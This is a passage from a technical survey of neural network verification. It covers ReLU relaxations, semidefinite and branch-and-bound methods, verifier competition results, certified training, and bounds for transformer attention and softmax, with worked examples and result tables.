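The triangle's upper line, ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½, is the average of the two bounds, so it is never lower than both. The second bound limits x₂ + y to at most 1, which is the exact maximum. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Baader and colleagues, because they use "single-neuron" only for relaxations of the ReLU itself and group this method with multi-neuron methods.

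The same idea closes the gap in the earlier two-ReLU example, where linear bounds gave 3 and the exact maximum was 2. There, y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.

A neuron with 100 inputs has up to about 5 × 10³⁰ such inequalities, but a verifier needs only a few of them. The algorithm of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues takes a point in the relaxed problem and finds the inequality that the point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. They use it in two verifiers. The fast one starts from DeepPoly's lines, finds the worst point of the relaxed problem, and replaces upper lines that are too loose there. The slow one adds the new inequalities to the triangle linear program in three rounds.

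They tested both on seven image classifiers, using the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images. The table shows how many images each method verified on four of these networks. The last column gives the number of images on which gradient attacks failed, which is an upper limit on how many any verifier can verify.

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle linear program | New, fast | New, linear program | Attack failed |
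|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 100 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 842 |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 911 |
| Digits, large convolutional, certified training | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 831 |
| Colour photographs, small convolutional | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 482 |

Like LP-ALL, the triangle linear program computes bounds for every neuron, so its column shows the limit of relaxing each neuron separately. The fast method verified more images than the linear program on all seven networks except the one with certified training. On the nine-layer network, the fast method took 57 seconds per image and the linear program took 47 minutes.

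The barrier therefore applies to one way of describing a neuron, and a modest change to that description is enough to overcome it. But many images remain undecided. On the first network, there are 413 images that the best method cannot verify and the attack cannot break. The new inequalities still assume that the inputs of each neuron vary within a box, and they do not link the errors of different neurons in a layer.

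### Relaxing whole layers together

The obvious next step is to relax all neurons of a layer jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev study the theoretical limits of this approach in *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (2024; conference version 2026, titled *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*). Their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation computes the smallest convex region that contains all of each layer's input-output pairs. It bounds the maximum of any number of inputs exactly, by taking the maximum of two numbers at a time and using the inequality y ≤ 1 − x₂ at each step.

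Yet it also fails on some networks. In one example from the paper, the inputs lie in [−1, 1]² and the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex region that contains these two points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. But no input produces the midpoint, because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive, and the true minimum is 1. Constraints on later layers can't exclude the midpoint, since each constraint concerns only one layer.

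Mao and colleagues conclude that the error can be arbitrarily large, because multiplying the last layer's weights by a large constant scales up the error. This also scales up the range of the output, so the error relative to that range stays the same. The relative error in the example is still serious, because the true output lies between 1 and 2 and the gap is at least as large as that whole range.

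Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem either, even if each group covers 99 percent of the network's depth. The proof inserts layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no group reaches from the first part of the original network to the second. Only a relaxation of the entire network is always exact, and computing that is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues therefore suggest dropping "single-neuron" from the name of the barrier. Their padded networks are artificial, though, and the theorem doesn't estimate the gap on trained networks.

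They also prove that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact if the verifier either rewrites the network so that extra neurons carry the original inputs through to the last layer, or splits the perturbation set into enough pieces and bounds each one separately. Both results assume a relaxation that takes too much computation for large networks.

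## What narrows the gap and what it costs

A relaxation can give tighter bounds than the triangles by relating just two neurons to each other instead of a whole layer, as in the earlier network with two inputs and two ReLUs. There, the triangles gave an upper bound of 3 on g = y₁ + y₂, although the exact maximum is 2. They allow outputs of y₁ = y₂ = 1.5 at the input (1, 0), where z₁ = z₂ = 1 and the real outputs are both 1.

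### Constraints on several neurons at once

The sum z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁ and the difference z₁ − z₂ equals 2x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) therefore fill a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The axes cut this diamond into four triangles, one for each combination of signs, and on each triangle both ReLUs are linear. A linear inequality that holds at the corners of all four triangles therefore holds everywhere. At those corners, (y₁, y₂) is (2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, 0), which proves that

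y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.

Adding this inequality to the relaxation lowers U from 3 to 2 and closes the gap. The inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues gave the same bound by relating each ReLU to the network's inputs, whereas this one relates the two ReLUs directly.

*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) lists kPoly and PRIMA among the verifiers that relax several neurons together. This is difficult because there are so many possible groups. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a group of k neurons can have 2ᵏ combinations of signs. A verifier can process only some of the groups, and it isn't known in advance which ones matter for the final bound.

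### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons without choosing groups. They start from an exact description of the ReLU:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The last equation forces y to be either 0 or z. The input box becomes x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1. These conditions contain products, so the relaxation replaces each product of two quantities with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix P. If every new variable equals its product, P has rank one and the description is exact. The relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the weaker condition that P is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀPv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Any such matrix with a 1 in the corner (the entry for 1 · 1) is a table of average products for some random choice of values, so the relaxation effectively requires the equations to hold only on average.

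In the example, adding y₁² = y₁z₁ to y₂² = y₂z₂ and rearranging gives

(y₁ + y₂ − x₁)² + (y₁ − y₂ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

The right side is at most 2, so y₁ + y₂ can exceed x₁ by at most √2. This gives U = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which is below the 3 from triangles but still above 2. The relaxation cannot reduce U further because it permits an even mixture of two impossible settings. Both have x₁ = 1, but one has x₂ = 1 with outputs (1.71, 0.71) and the other has x₂ = −1 with outputs (0.71, 1.71). y₁² is 0.5 below y₁z₁ in the first setting and 0.5 above it in the second, so the errors average to zero.

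For n neurons, the matrix has on the order of n² entries, and each step of a standard solver takes on the order of n³ operations. Lan and colleagues describe an equivalent relaxation that needs less computation because it uses one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. Its bounds remain considerably loose on large networks, even with extra constraints from the triangles.

Adding more constraints on the products can tighten the relaxation. Neither y nor y − z can be negative, so the product of any two such quantities, from the same neuron or different ones, must also be non-negative. In the mixture above, (y₁ − z₁)(y₂ − z₂) is about −0.21 in both settings, so requiring this product to be non-negative excludes the mixture and brings the bound below 2.41. The result is called a doubly non-negative relaxation, and *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster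 way to solve it.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on networks with random weights and two inputs. On 100 networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, it matched an exact mixed-integer solver in 95 percent of cases, while the standard semidefinite relaxation often left a clear gap. They then varied width and depth, using hidden layers of four neurons for the deeper networks. The standard relaxation got looser as the networks grew, but the doubly non-negative relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances. They note that it is an open question whether this relaxation stays as tight on large trained networks.

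The speed comes from writing the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of variables grows with n instead of n². But the new problem has local optima, and a solver that stops at one returns a value that may be below the relaxation's maximum, and possibly below M, so it isn't a sound bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore try to prove that each solution is globally optimal. They recovered the best bound in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the network's shape, and their check never passed a suboptimal solution as optimal.

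However, this check currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the one the factorization was meant to avoid. The timing comparison covers only the first step, on networks with all weights equal to 1 and a single point as the perturbation set. The standard solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, while the factored version kept scaling roughly linearly. This scaling is encouraging, but there is no fast way yet to get a sound bound from the factored version.

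### Semidefinite bounds at the cost of line bounds

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes less from the semidefinite relaxation but works on much larger networks. It handles perturbations whose Euclidean length is limited, which form a ball. Linear bound propagation computes its linear bounds over the smallest box around that ball, so the bounds must also hold at the box's corners. With n coordinates, the corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

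For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the disk of radius 1, the usual upper lines add up to ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1. Since ½x₁ + ½x₂ is at most 0.71 on the disk, the bound is 1.71. *SDP-CROWN* keeps the slopes and recomputes the constant, using a semidefinite relaxation of the disk itself. The constant drops from 1 to 0.71 and the bound to 1.41, the exact maximum √2. For one layer of n ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that their constant is the best possible for the given slopes, and that it can be up to √n times smaller than the usual one. The constant has a closed form with one extra parameter per layer, which the verifier optimizes along with the slopes of α-CROWN.

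The table compares certified accuracy on the first 200 test images for each of four networks, with the average time per image in brackets. β-CROWN extends α-CROWN by splitting the problem into cases. The Lipschitz column uses a much simpler method, which multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch distances.

| Network | Attacked accuracy | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN |
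|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 54% | 1.5% (1 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| Digits, large convolutional | 84% | 0% (66 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% | 79.5% (88 s) |
| Photographs, CNN-C | 47% | 24.5% (6 s) | 35.5% (63 s) | 36.5% | 42.5% (10 s) |
| Photographs, large convolutional | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% | 63.5% (73 s) |

On the last network, which has about 65,000 neurons, the new constant reduces the undecided share of images from 70 to 9 percent. On the smallest network, β-CROWN certifies slightly more images, and a full semidefinite relaxation certifies 53 percent, almost all the images on which the attack failed. The semidefinite relaxation takes about 18 minutes per image there and was too slow for all the other networks.

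Two things limit how far these results carry over. First, Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which is why even the simple method beats α-CROWN everywhere. Second, the improvement comes from no longer enclosing a ball in a box, which loses precision at the input. A perturbation set that limits each pixel separately is already a box, so there is no such loss to remove.

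### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound keeps the fast relaxation but applies it to smaller problems. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU with input z and bounds the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. If a case's bound is still above the threshold, the verifier splits that case again. The overall bound is the largest bound among the remaining cases.

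In the two-ReLU example, this takes two splits:

| Case | g in this case | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No split | y₁ + y₂ | 3 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | y₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ + y₂ | 3 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | z₁ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2 |

Splitting on z₁ gives a bound of 2 on the side where the first ReLU is off (z₁ ≤ 0). On the other side the bound is still 3, because y₂ ≤ ½z₂ + 1 is 1 too high at the input (1, 1). Splitting that side on z₂ removes the last relaxation. All three final cases then have bounds of 2, so the gap is zero. The verifier didn't need to split the z₁ ≤ 0 side again, and skipping such splits is how branch and bound can avoid checking every combination of signs.

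A split makes a ReLU linear and also rules out part of the perturbation set. A verifier that ignores the second effect loses information. In the last case g = 2x₁, so such a verifier gets a lower bound of −2, at x₁ = −1. But x₁ = −1 would make z₁ + z₂ = −2, which contradicts the assumption that neither z₁ nor z₂ is negative.

β-CROWN uses the assumption through multipliers β₁ and β₂, which cannot be negative. In this case z₁ and z₂ are at least zero, so

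g ≥ 2x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂.

The minimum of the right side over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the case. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right side is 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0, so the lower bound rises from −2 to 0, the exact minimum. The program optimizes the multipliers by gradient steps, as α-CROWN optimizes slopes. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound. A GPU can process thousands of cases in parallel this way, without a linear programming solver.

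### Why the number of cases explodes

Each split can double the number of cases, so k unstable neurons can lead to 2ᵏ cases. Bounds often fall below the threshold long before that, but in some simple networks they don't. One example consists of n copies of the two-ReLU network, each with its own two inputs, whose outputs are added together. The exact maximum is 2n, while the bound without splits is 3n. Suppose the claim is that the sum never exceeds 2n + ½.

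To prove a case, the verifier needs a bound of 2 for every copy, since a single copy with a bound of 3 is enough to exceed the threshold. Lowering the bound to 2 takes three cases per copy, and these counts multiply across copies, so n copies require at least 3ⁿ cases. A network with 20 copies has only 40 ReLUs but requires at least 3.5 billion cases, approximately.

Yet 20 inequalities of the form y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, one per copy, prove the same claim without splitting. Such inequalities are called cutting planes. They hold for the real network but exclude some solutions of the relaxation. GCP-CROWN obtains them from a mixed-integer solver and adds them to the bound with multipliers, much as β-CROWN does with splits. A later method, BICCOS, also derives them from cases it has already proved during branching. For instance, if the verifier has proved the claim for every input that makes neurons 5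 and 9 both active, it can require in all remaining cases that at most one of them is active. Both methods help when a few inequalities cover many cases, but finding good ones takes time.

GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues developed, extends the same idea beyond ReLUs by splitting the input interval of any nonlinear operation at a chosen point. But a smooth nonlinear function is still curved after a split, so some relaxation error remains. For example, the straight line above x² on an interval of width L is up to L²/4 too high, and halving the interval cuts this error to a quarter. More splits can bring the bound as close to the exact maximum as desired, but the error never reaches zero, so a claim whose threshold is close to M may need a great many splits.

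Splitting can also be combined with tighter relaxations. Lan and colleagues branch on top of a semidefinite relaxation and prove that the gap can in principle shrink to zero. Each case then takes more computation, so there is a trade-off between the number of cases and the work each one requires.

### How many problems this solves

The yearly verifier competition provides the broadest comparison. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 3,373 problems on 467 networks in the main track. The table shows the four highest-ranked tools and SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases.

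| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

"Wrong" includes counterexamples that were missing or failed the organizers' check. (Vibecheck is an odd case. Two researchers built it in about two months with an AI coding tool, and it came second.)

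The basic tool, SuperSimple, refutes nearly as many claims as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proves little more than a quarter as many. So the sophisticated tools mainly improve the bound, rather than the search for counterexamples. Branching is only part of the reason, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, and the people who proposed the problems had removed many easy ones. For CIFAR-100, they discarded every image that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple proved none of the 200 remaining problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 127, refuted 33 and left 40 undecided.

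Because of this selection, the 6 percent that α,β-CROWN left undecided also depends on which networks and radii people submit and how much time they allow, so it is not an estimate of how often verification fails in general. The competition does show progress on fixed problems. The collision avoidance networks from 2017 once took from seconds to days per property. Three tools now settle all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Four tools also solved all 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, the kind of network that appears in hardness proofs. The worst case is still exponential, but problems of this size don't always trigger it.

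Another benchmark shows how much the computation needed for verification depends on the way a network is written. It includes original networks and versions rewritten by the tool Relusplitter, which compute the same functions with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, while SuperSimple solved 52.

The "wrong" column probably undercounts errors. The correct answer is usually unknown, so the organizers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 problems about small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123, and ACT, a lower-ranked tool, reported proofs for all 200. ACT received no penalty there, although it gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The proposers of the 200 problems had already excluded images on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded, so counterexamples would be very hard to find even if some of the proofs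 are false. Ladner and colleagues include the proposers' warning that this set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method, but a faulty verifier that reports every problem as proved would get the same score, so ACT's result here is not evidence of tight bounds.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

Unlike the methods so far, certified training changes the network's weights so that a bound that is fast to compute becomes tight. In the version by Gowal and colleagues, the program computes IBP bounds during training and uses them to form the worst scores they allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and the other classes at their upper bounds. It then minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at these worst scores. IBP is differentiable almost everywhere and fast enough to run at every training step.

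A variant of the two-ReLU network shows what this does to the weights. Let

z₁ = x₁ + tx₂ and z₂ = x₁ − tx₂,

where t is a weight between 0 and 1. The exact maximum of g is 2 for every such t. The IBP bound is 2 + 2t, since each ReLU separately can reach 1 + t. Training that pushes the bound down therefore pushes t towards zero, although this does nothing for the true worst case. At t = 0 the gap is gone, but g has become 2·ReLU(x₁) and no longer depends on x₂ at all. If x₂ carried useful information, the network has lost it.

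Interval bound propagation is loose where paths of opposite sign cancel, as Mao and colleagues showed, so training against its bounds discourages such cancellation. This makes the network easier to verify, but the network can express less. The benefit for verification can still be large, as Salman and colleagues showed with digit classifiers.

Certified training produces a different network, with different outputs and usually lower accuracy, so a certificate for that network is no evidence about the original. Someone assessing a finished model can use tighter relaxations or split the problem into more cases, but retraining helps only if they are willing to replace the model and accept any loss of accuracy.

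### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Networks trained with IBP have often reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter bounds such as DeepZ or CROWN, even though a tighter relaxation penalizes the network less for errors that exist only in the relaxation. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to how the bounds change as the weights change.

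CROWN's bounds can jump because its rule sets each lower slope to either 1 or 0. The original two-ReLU example lies on the border between these choices. A tiny decrease in the two biases switches both slopes from 1 to 0, and the lower bound on g jumps from −2 to 0. Gradient descent follows the local gradient of the loss, which doesn't reflect such jumps.

DeepZ's bounds change continuously, but small changes to the weights can alter them in ways that make optimization difficult. The paper calls this sensitivity. In its measurements on networks for handwritten digits, CROWN had more discontinuities than the other relaxations, and DeepZ was highly sensitive from very early in training. IBP has the loosest bounds of these methods, but it is less affected by both problems.

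For verification, a bound has to be low at only one set of weights, but during training it has to guide the optimizer through many.

 

### What newer methods achieve

Recent methods try to put less weight on the IBP penalty. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the loss at inputs found by an attack and the loss from IBP bounds. This constrains the network less, but IBP alone can no longer verify it well, so after training a branch-and-bound verifier has to handle the inputs that IBP can't verify.

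*CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main certified training algorithms under the same conditions with well-tuned settings. Almost all of them did better than their original papers had reported, and the newer algorithms' advantage over the older ones shrank considerably, so part of the apparent progress had come from badly tuned baselines. The benchmark also found that cleverly reducing regularization is crucial, especially at large radii, and that certified networks make many of the same mistakes.

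Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper limit on the share of images that are truly robust. Attacked accuracy is usually used as this limit.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
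|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

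Ordinary training reaches well over 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the loss of accuracy is substantial, particularly at the larger radius. At that radius, however, the verifier determines the share of robust images to within about 1.3 percentage points, and most of the images it cannot certify either have a counterexample or are misclassified even without a perturbation.

At radius 2/255, the networks are more accurate but harder to verify. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points below that of the standard one, yet its upper limit is 2 points higher. The wide network may be less robust, or the verifier may just run out of time on it more often. The results, with 1,000 seconds per image, don't show which.

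## Why attention is harder to bound

Fixing the sign of every ReLU input makes a ReLU network linear, but an attention layer stays nonlinear because it multiplies varying quantities together. Suppose a perturbation changes the vector of one token. In the first attention layer, most products still have a constant factor. For example, the product of an unchanged token's query and the changed token's key is linear in the perturbation, so it needs no relaxation. But every token that attends to the changed one receives an altered output. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observed in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that changing one token therefore perturbs all positions from the second layer on. In those layers, queries, keys, attention weights and values all vary at once.

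### Products of queries and keys

A score is a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the query and the key. Take one product xy, with both factors in [−1, 1]. Since 1 + x and 1 − y are never negative, neither is their product, which gives the first of these two bounds. The second follows in the same way from 1 − x and 1 + y:

xy ≤ 1 + x − y and xy ≤ 1 − x + y.

At the centre of the square, both planes have the value 1, although xy = 0. In general, the error at the centre equals the product of the two half-widths, and no other bounding plane has a smaller error there. A GPT-2 attention score is the sum of 64 such products, divided by 8. If every query and key coordinate has half-width 0.5, the upper bound at the unperturbed input exceeds the true score by 64 · 0.25/8 = 2. With half-widths of 0.05, the error is only 0.02. Since the softmax exponentiates scores, an error of 2 multiplies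 a key's weight before normalization by about 7.4.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first transformer verifier in 2020, using the same back-substitution as CROWN. For the upper bound on a product it always uses the first plane, because no plane has a smaller average error over the square. But Huang and colleagues noticed that every mixture of the two planes has the same average error. The choice can still matter a great deal for the final bound. Take g = xy + x − y, whose exact maximum on the square is 1:

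| Upper bound used for xy | Average error | Resulting bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + x − y | 1 | 5 |
| equal mixture, which is 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 − x + y | 1 | 1 |

For xy − x + y, the order reverses. Huang and colleagues therefore make the mixture a parameter and optimize it by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with slopes.

They also tried tangent planes to the curved bound 1 − ½(x − y)², which lies above xy on the square and is closer to it on average than any plane. A tangent plane has the form 1 + d(x − y) + ½d². For d between −1 and 1, some mixture has the same slope without the extra ½d², so the mixture is never worse. This may explain why the tangent planes gave smaller average certified radii than the mixtures in every experiment.

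Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same mixtures by another route. The smaller of two planes P₁ and P₂ is exactly

P₁ − ReLU(P₁ − P₂).

Replacing the ReLU by its lower line αz, with α between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂, so any method for choosing the lower slope of a ReLU also gives a plane for a product. Liu and colleagues tried gradient optimization and DeepPoly's rule, which minimizes the area of the relaxation.

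The first option's rule, as the paper describes it, compares how far the ReLU's input extends above and below zero. If the verifier computes these two distances from the intervals for x and y, as the paper's formula prescribes, they are always equal and the comparison ends in a tie. In the example, P₁ − P₂ = 2(x − y), which runs from −4 to 4. Yet the rule changed the experimental results, so the program must compute the range differently or break ties by a convention that the paper does not state.

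### Certified radii and depth

Huang and colleagues tested their planes on small classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. For one word at a time, they searched for the largest radius within which the verifier could prove that no change to the word's vector alters the answer. The table shows the average radii, measured in Euclidean distance, over 60 word positions in Yelp reviews and 50 in sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

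| Data | Attention layers | Shi and colleagues | Optimized mixtures | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3232 | 5% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2213 | 5% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1415 | 9% |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3362 | 2% |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2786 | 3% |

With the older method, the certified radius falls by 58 percent from one to three layers on Yelp and by 42 percent on SST. The models were trained separately and the paper reports no attacks on them, so the deeper models may be more fragile, or the bounds may just be looser. A second experiment suggests that looser bounds contribute to the drop. At a fixed radius, the optimized planes narrowed the intervals for the attention products more in later layers than in earlier ones, so the older method must have been losing more precision in the later layers.

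According to the paper's introduction, the new method verifies 85 percent of the instances that existing methods cannot. The experiments support a weaker claim, that it gives a larger radius than the older method in more than 85 percent of cases, usually by a few percent. On the one-layer SST model, the older fixed planes gave the largest radius in 43 of 150 cases across three ways of measuring distance. The mixtures include these planes as a special case, but gradient steps don't always find the best mixture. Optimization also takes longer, up to 100 seconds per check of a three-layer model instead of 21.

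Liu and colleagues tested deeper models on 140 verification tasks each. With one layer, the new radii were close to those of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, optimization certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large, and the faster rule up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, the new radii were at most about 2.7 times as large. These figures are the best individual cases, not averages. On the six-layer SST model, optimization raised the average time per task from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

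Bonaert and colleagues published another early verifier, DeepT, in 2021. It uses a kind of zonotope that can represent perturbations measured by different norms. Huang and colleagues report that DeepT is considerably faster than Shi and colleagues' backward method, but that its verification results are no better. Neither of the 2026 papers includes DeepT in its experiments.

### From scores to attention weights

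The softmax consists of exponentials, a sum and a division, and a verifier can relax each of these separately. In 2023, Wei and colleagues instead bounded each attention weight directly, from below by a convex function of the scores and from above by a concave one. GaLileo, published in 2024, constructs linear bounds for functions of several variables, including the softmax. Both methods relax the weights before accounting for how the rest of the network uses them.

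Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi take the later computation into account. When back-substitution reaches the softmax, it has already assigned a coefficient cⱼ to the weight of each key. If the verifier also has an interval for each score sⱼ, it needs the largest value of

Σⱼ cⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

with every score in its interval. Their method, Vertex-Softmax, computes this maximum exactly.

The expression is a weighted average of the coefficients. Raising one key's score moves the average towards that key's coefficient, so the average increases if the coefficient is above it and decreases if the coefficient is below it. The average can therefore reach its maximum with every score at an end of its interval. For K keys there are 2ᴷ such combinations, but in the best one, keys with coefficients above the maximum average have their highest scores and keys with coefficients below it have their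 lowest. After sorting the keys from largest coefficient to smallest, the verifier only has to try each possible number of keys from the top of the list to set to their highest scores, which leaves K + 1 candidates.

Take three keys with coefficients 5, 4 and 0, whose scores all lie between 0 and ln 3. Each exponential is then between 1 and 3:

| Keys with raised scores | Weighted average |
|---|---|
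| none | (5 + 4 + 0)/3 = 3 |
| first | (15 + 4 + 0)/5 = 3.8 |
| first and second | (15 + 12 + 0)/7 ≈ 3.86 |
| all | (15 + 12 + 0)/9 = 3 |

The maximum of the weighted average is 27/7, or about 3.86. Each weight on its own lies between 1/7 and 3/5, so bounding the weights separately gives 5 · 0.6 + 4 · 0.6 = 5.4. No weighted average can be this large, because the largest coefficient is 5. If the verifier also requires the weights to add up to 1, the bound falls to 4.03. With 128 keys, the exact maximum can be found by checking 129 candidates instead of about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations.

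Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi first compared the method with the bounds of Wei and colleagues on synthetic attention models. At radius 0.02, the new method reduced the average gap between the bound and the best attack by 13 percent with 4 keys (from 0.525 to 0.456) and by 20 percent with 128 keys (from 0.677 to 0.543). Since the new method has no softmax error once the score intervals are given, most of the measured gap on these models must come from the intervals, the other bounds in the calculation, or the attack falling short of the worst case.

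On trained image classifiers, the improvement over plain CROWN was often much larger. The digit models split an image into 16 or 49 patches and turn each patch into a token. The Fashion-MNIST model, which classifies pictures of clothing, also has a residual connection and a feed-forward network after the attention layer. For this model, the verifier computes both the CROWN bound and the new bound against each rival class and keeps the tighter one.

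| Classifier | Radius | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0 | 97.2 | correct images |
| Zeros and ones, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 | correct images |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 | correct images |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 | correct images |
| Clothing | 0.01 | 45.6 | 48.4 | all images |
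| Clothing | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 | all images |
| Clothing | 0.03 | 0.0 | 5.8 | all images |

The clothing classifier is right on 70.8 percent of unperturbed images, so even the new method does not certify most of its correct answers at radius 0.02.

The softmax calculation takes very little time. On two selected small attention models, Vertex-Softmax certified 62.5 and 50.0 percent of cases, while a branch-and-bound verifier allowed ten minutes per case certified 50.0 and 29.2 percent. Vertex-Softmax took less than a tenth of a second per case, compared with several minutes for branch and bound. On another model, which had a residual connection, α-CROWN did better than Vertex-Softmax at radius 0.03.

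### What score intervals leave out

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi name four remaining sources of error, one of which is that intervals don't capture how scores move together. Suppose two keys always have the same score t, which varies between −1 and 1. Both weights are then always one half, but the intervals also allow scores of 1 and −1, which would give the first key a weight of 0.88. Scores often move together because all scores at a position share one query.

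A second source of error is that intervals separate a token's score from its value, although both come from the same vector. Suppose a head reads a fixed token with score 0 and value 0, and another token with score t and value 2 − 2t, where t lies between 0 and ρ. The output is

(2 − 2t) · exp(t)/(1 + exp(t)).

It falls as t rises, so its exact maximum is 1, at t = 0. A verifier that tracks only intervals must allow for the highest score, ρ, and the highest value, 2, occurring together.

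| ρ | True output range | Bound from intervals | Gap relative to range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.462 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.945 to 1 | 1.050 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.99495 to 1 | 1.00500 | 99% |

The gap shrinks with the radius, but so does the amount the output can change, so the bound becomes no more informative. Ataei calls such a bound first-order because its gap is proportional to the radius.

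A better softmax bound cannot fix this. In another head with the same intervals, the score and the value could depend on different coordinates of the token and so vary independently. That head's output can reach the bound in the table. Any method that uses only the intervals must be valid for both heads, so it cannot return a smaller bound for the first. Ataei proves this for a similar two-key example, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that their bound is the best possible for given coefficients and score intervals.

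CROWN's linear bounds still depend on the input, so they can keep some of the relation between attention scores and values. This fits the results for clothing images, where adding the interval-based method helped little at radius 0.01 and more at 0.02.

The other two sources of error are familiar from ReLU networks. The verifier bounds the head's output at each position separately and adds the results, although the worst cases at different positions may occur on different inputs. The layers after attention also need relaxations, which start from the bounds on attention's output.

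### Layer normalization

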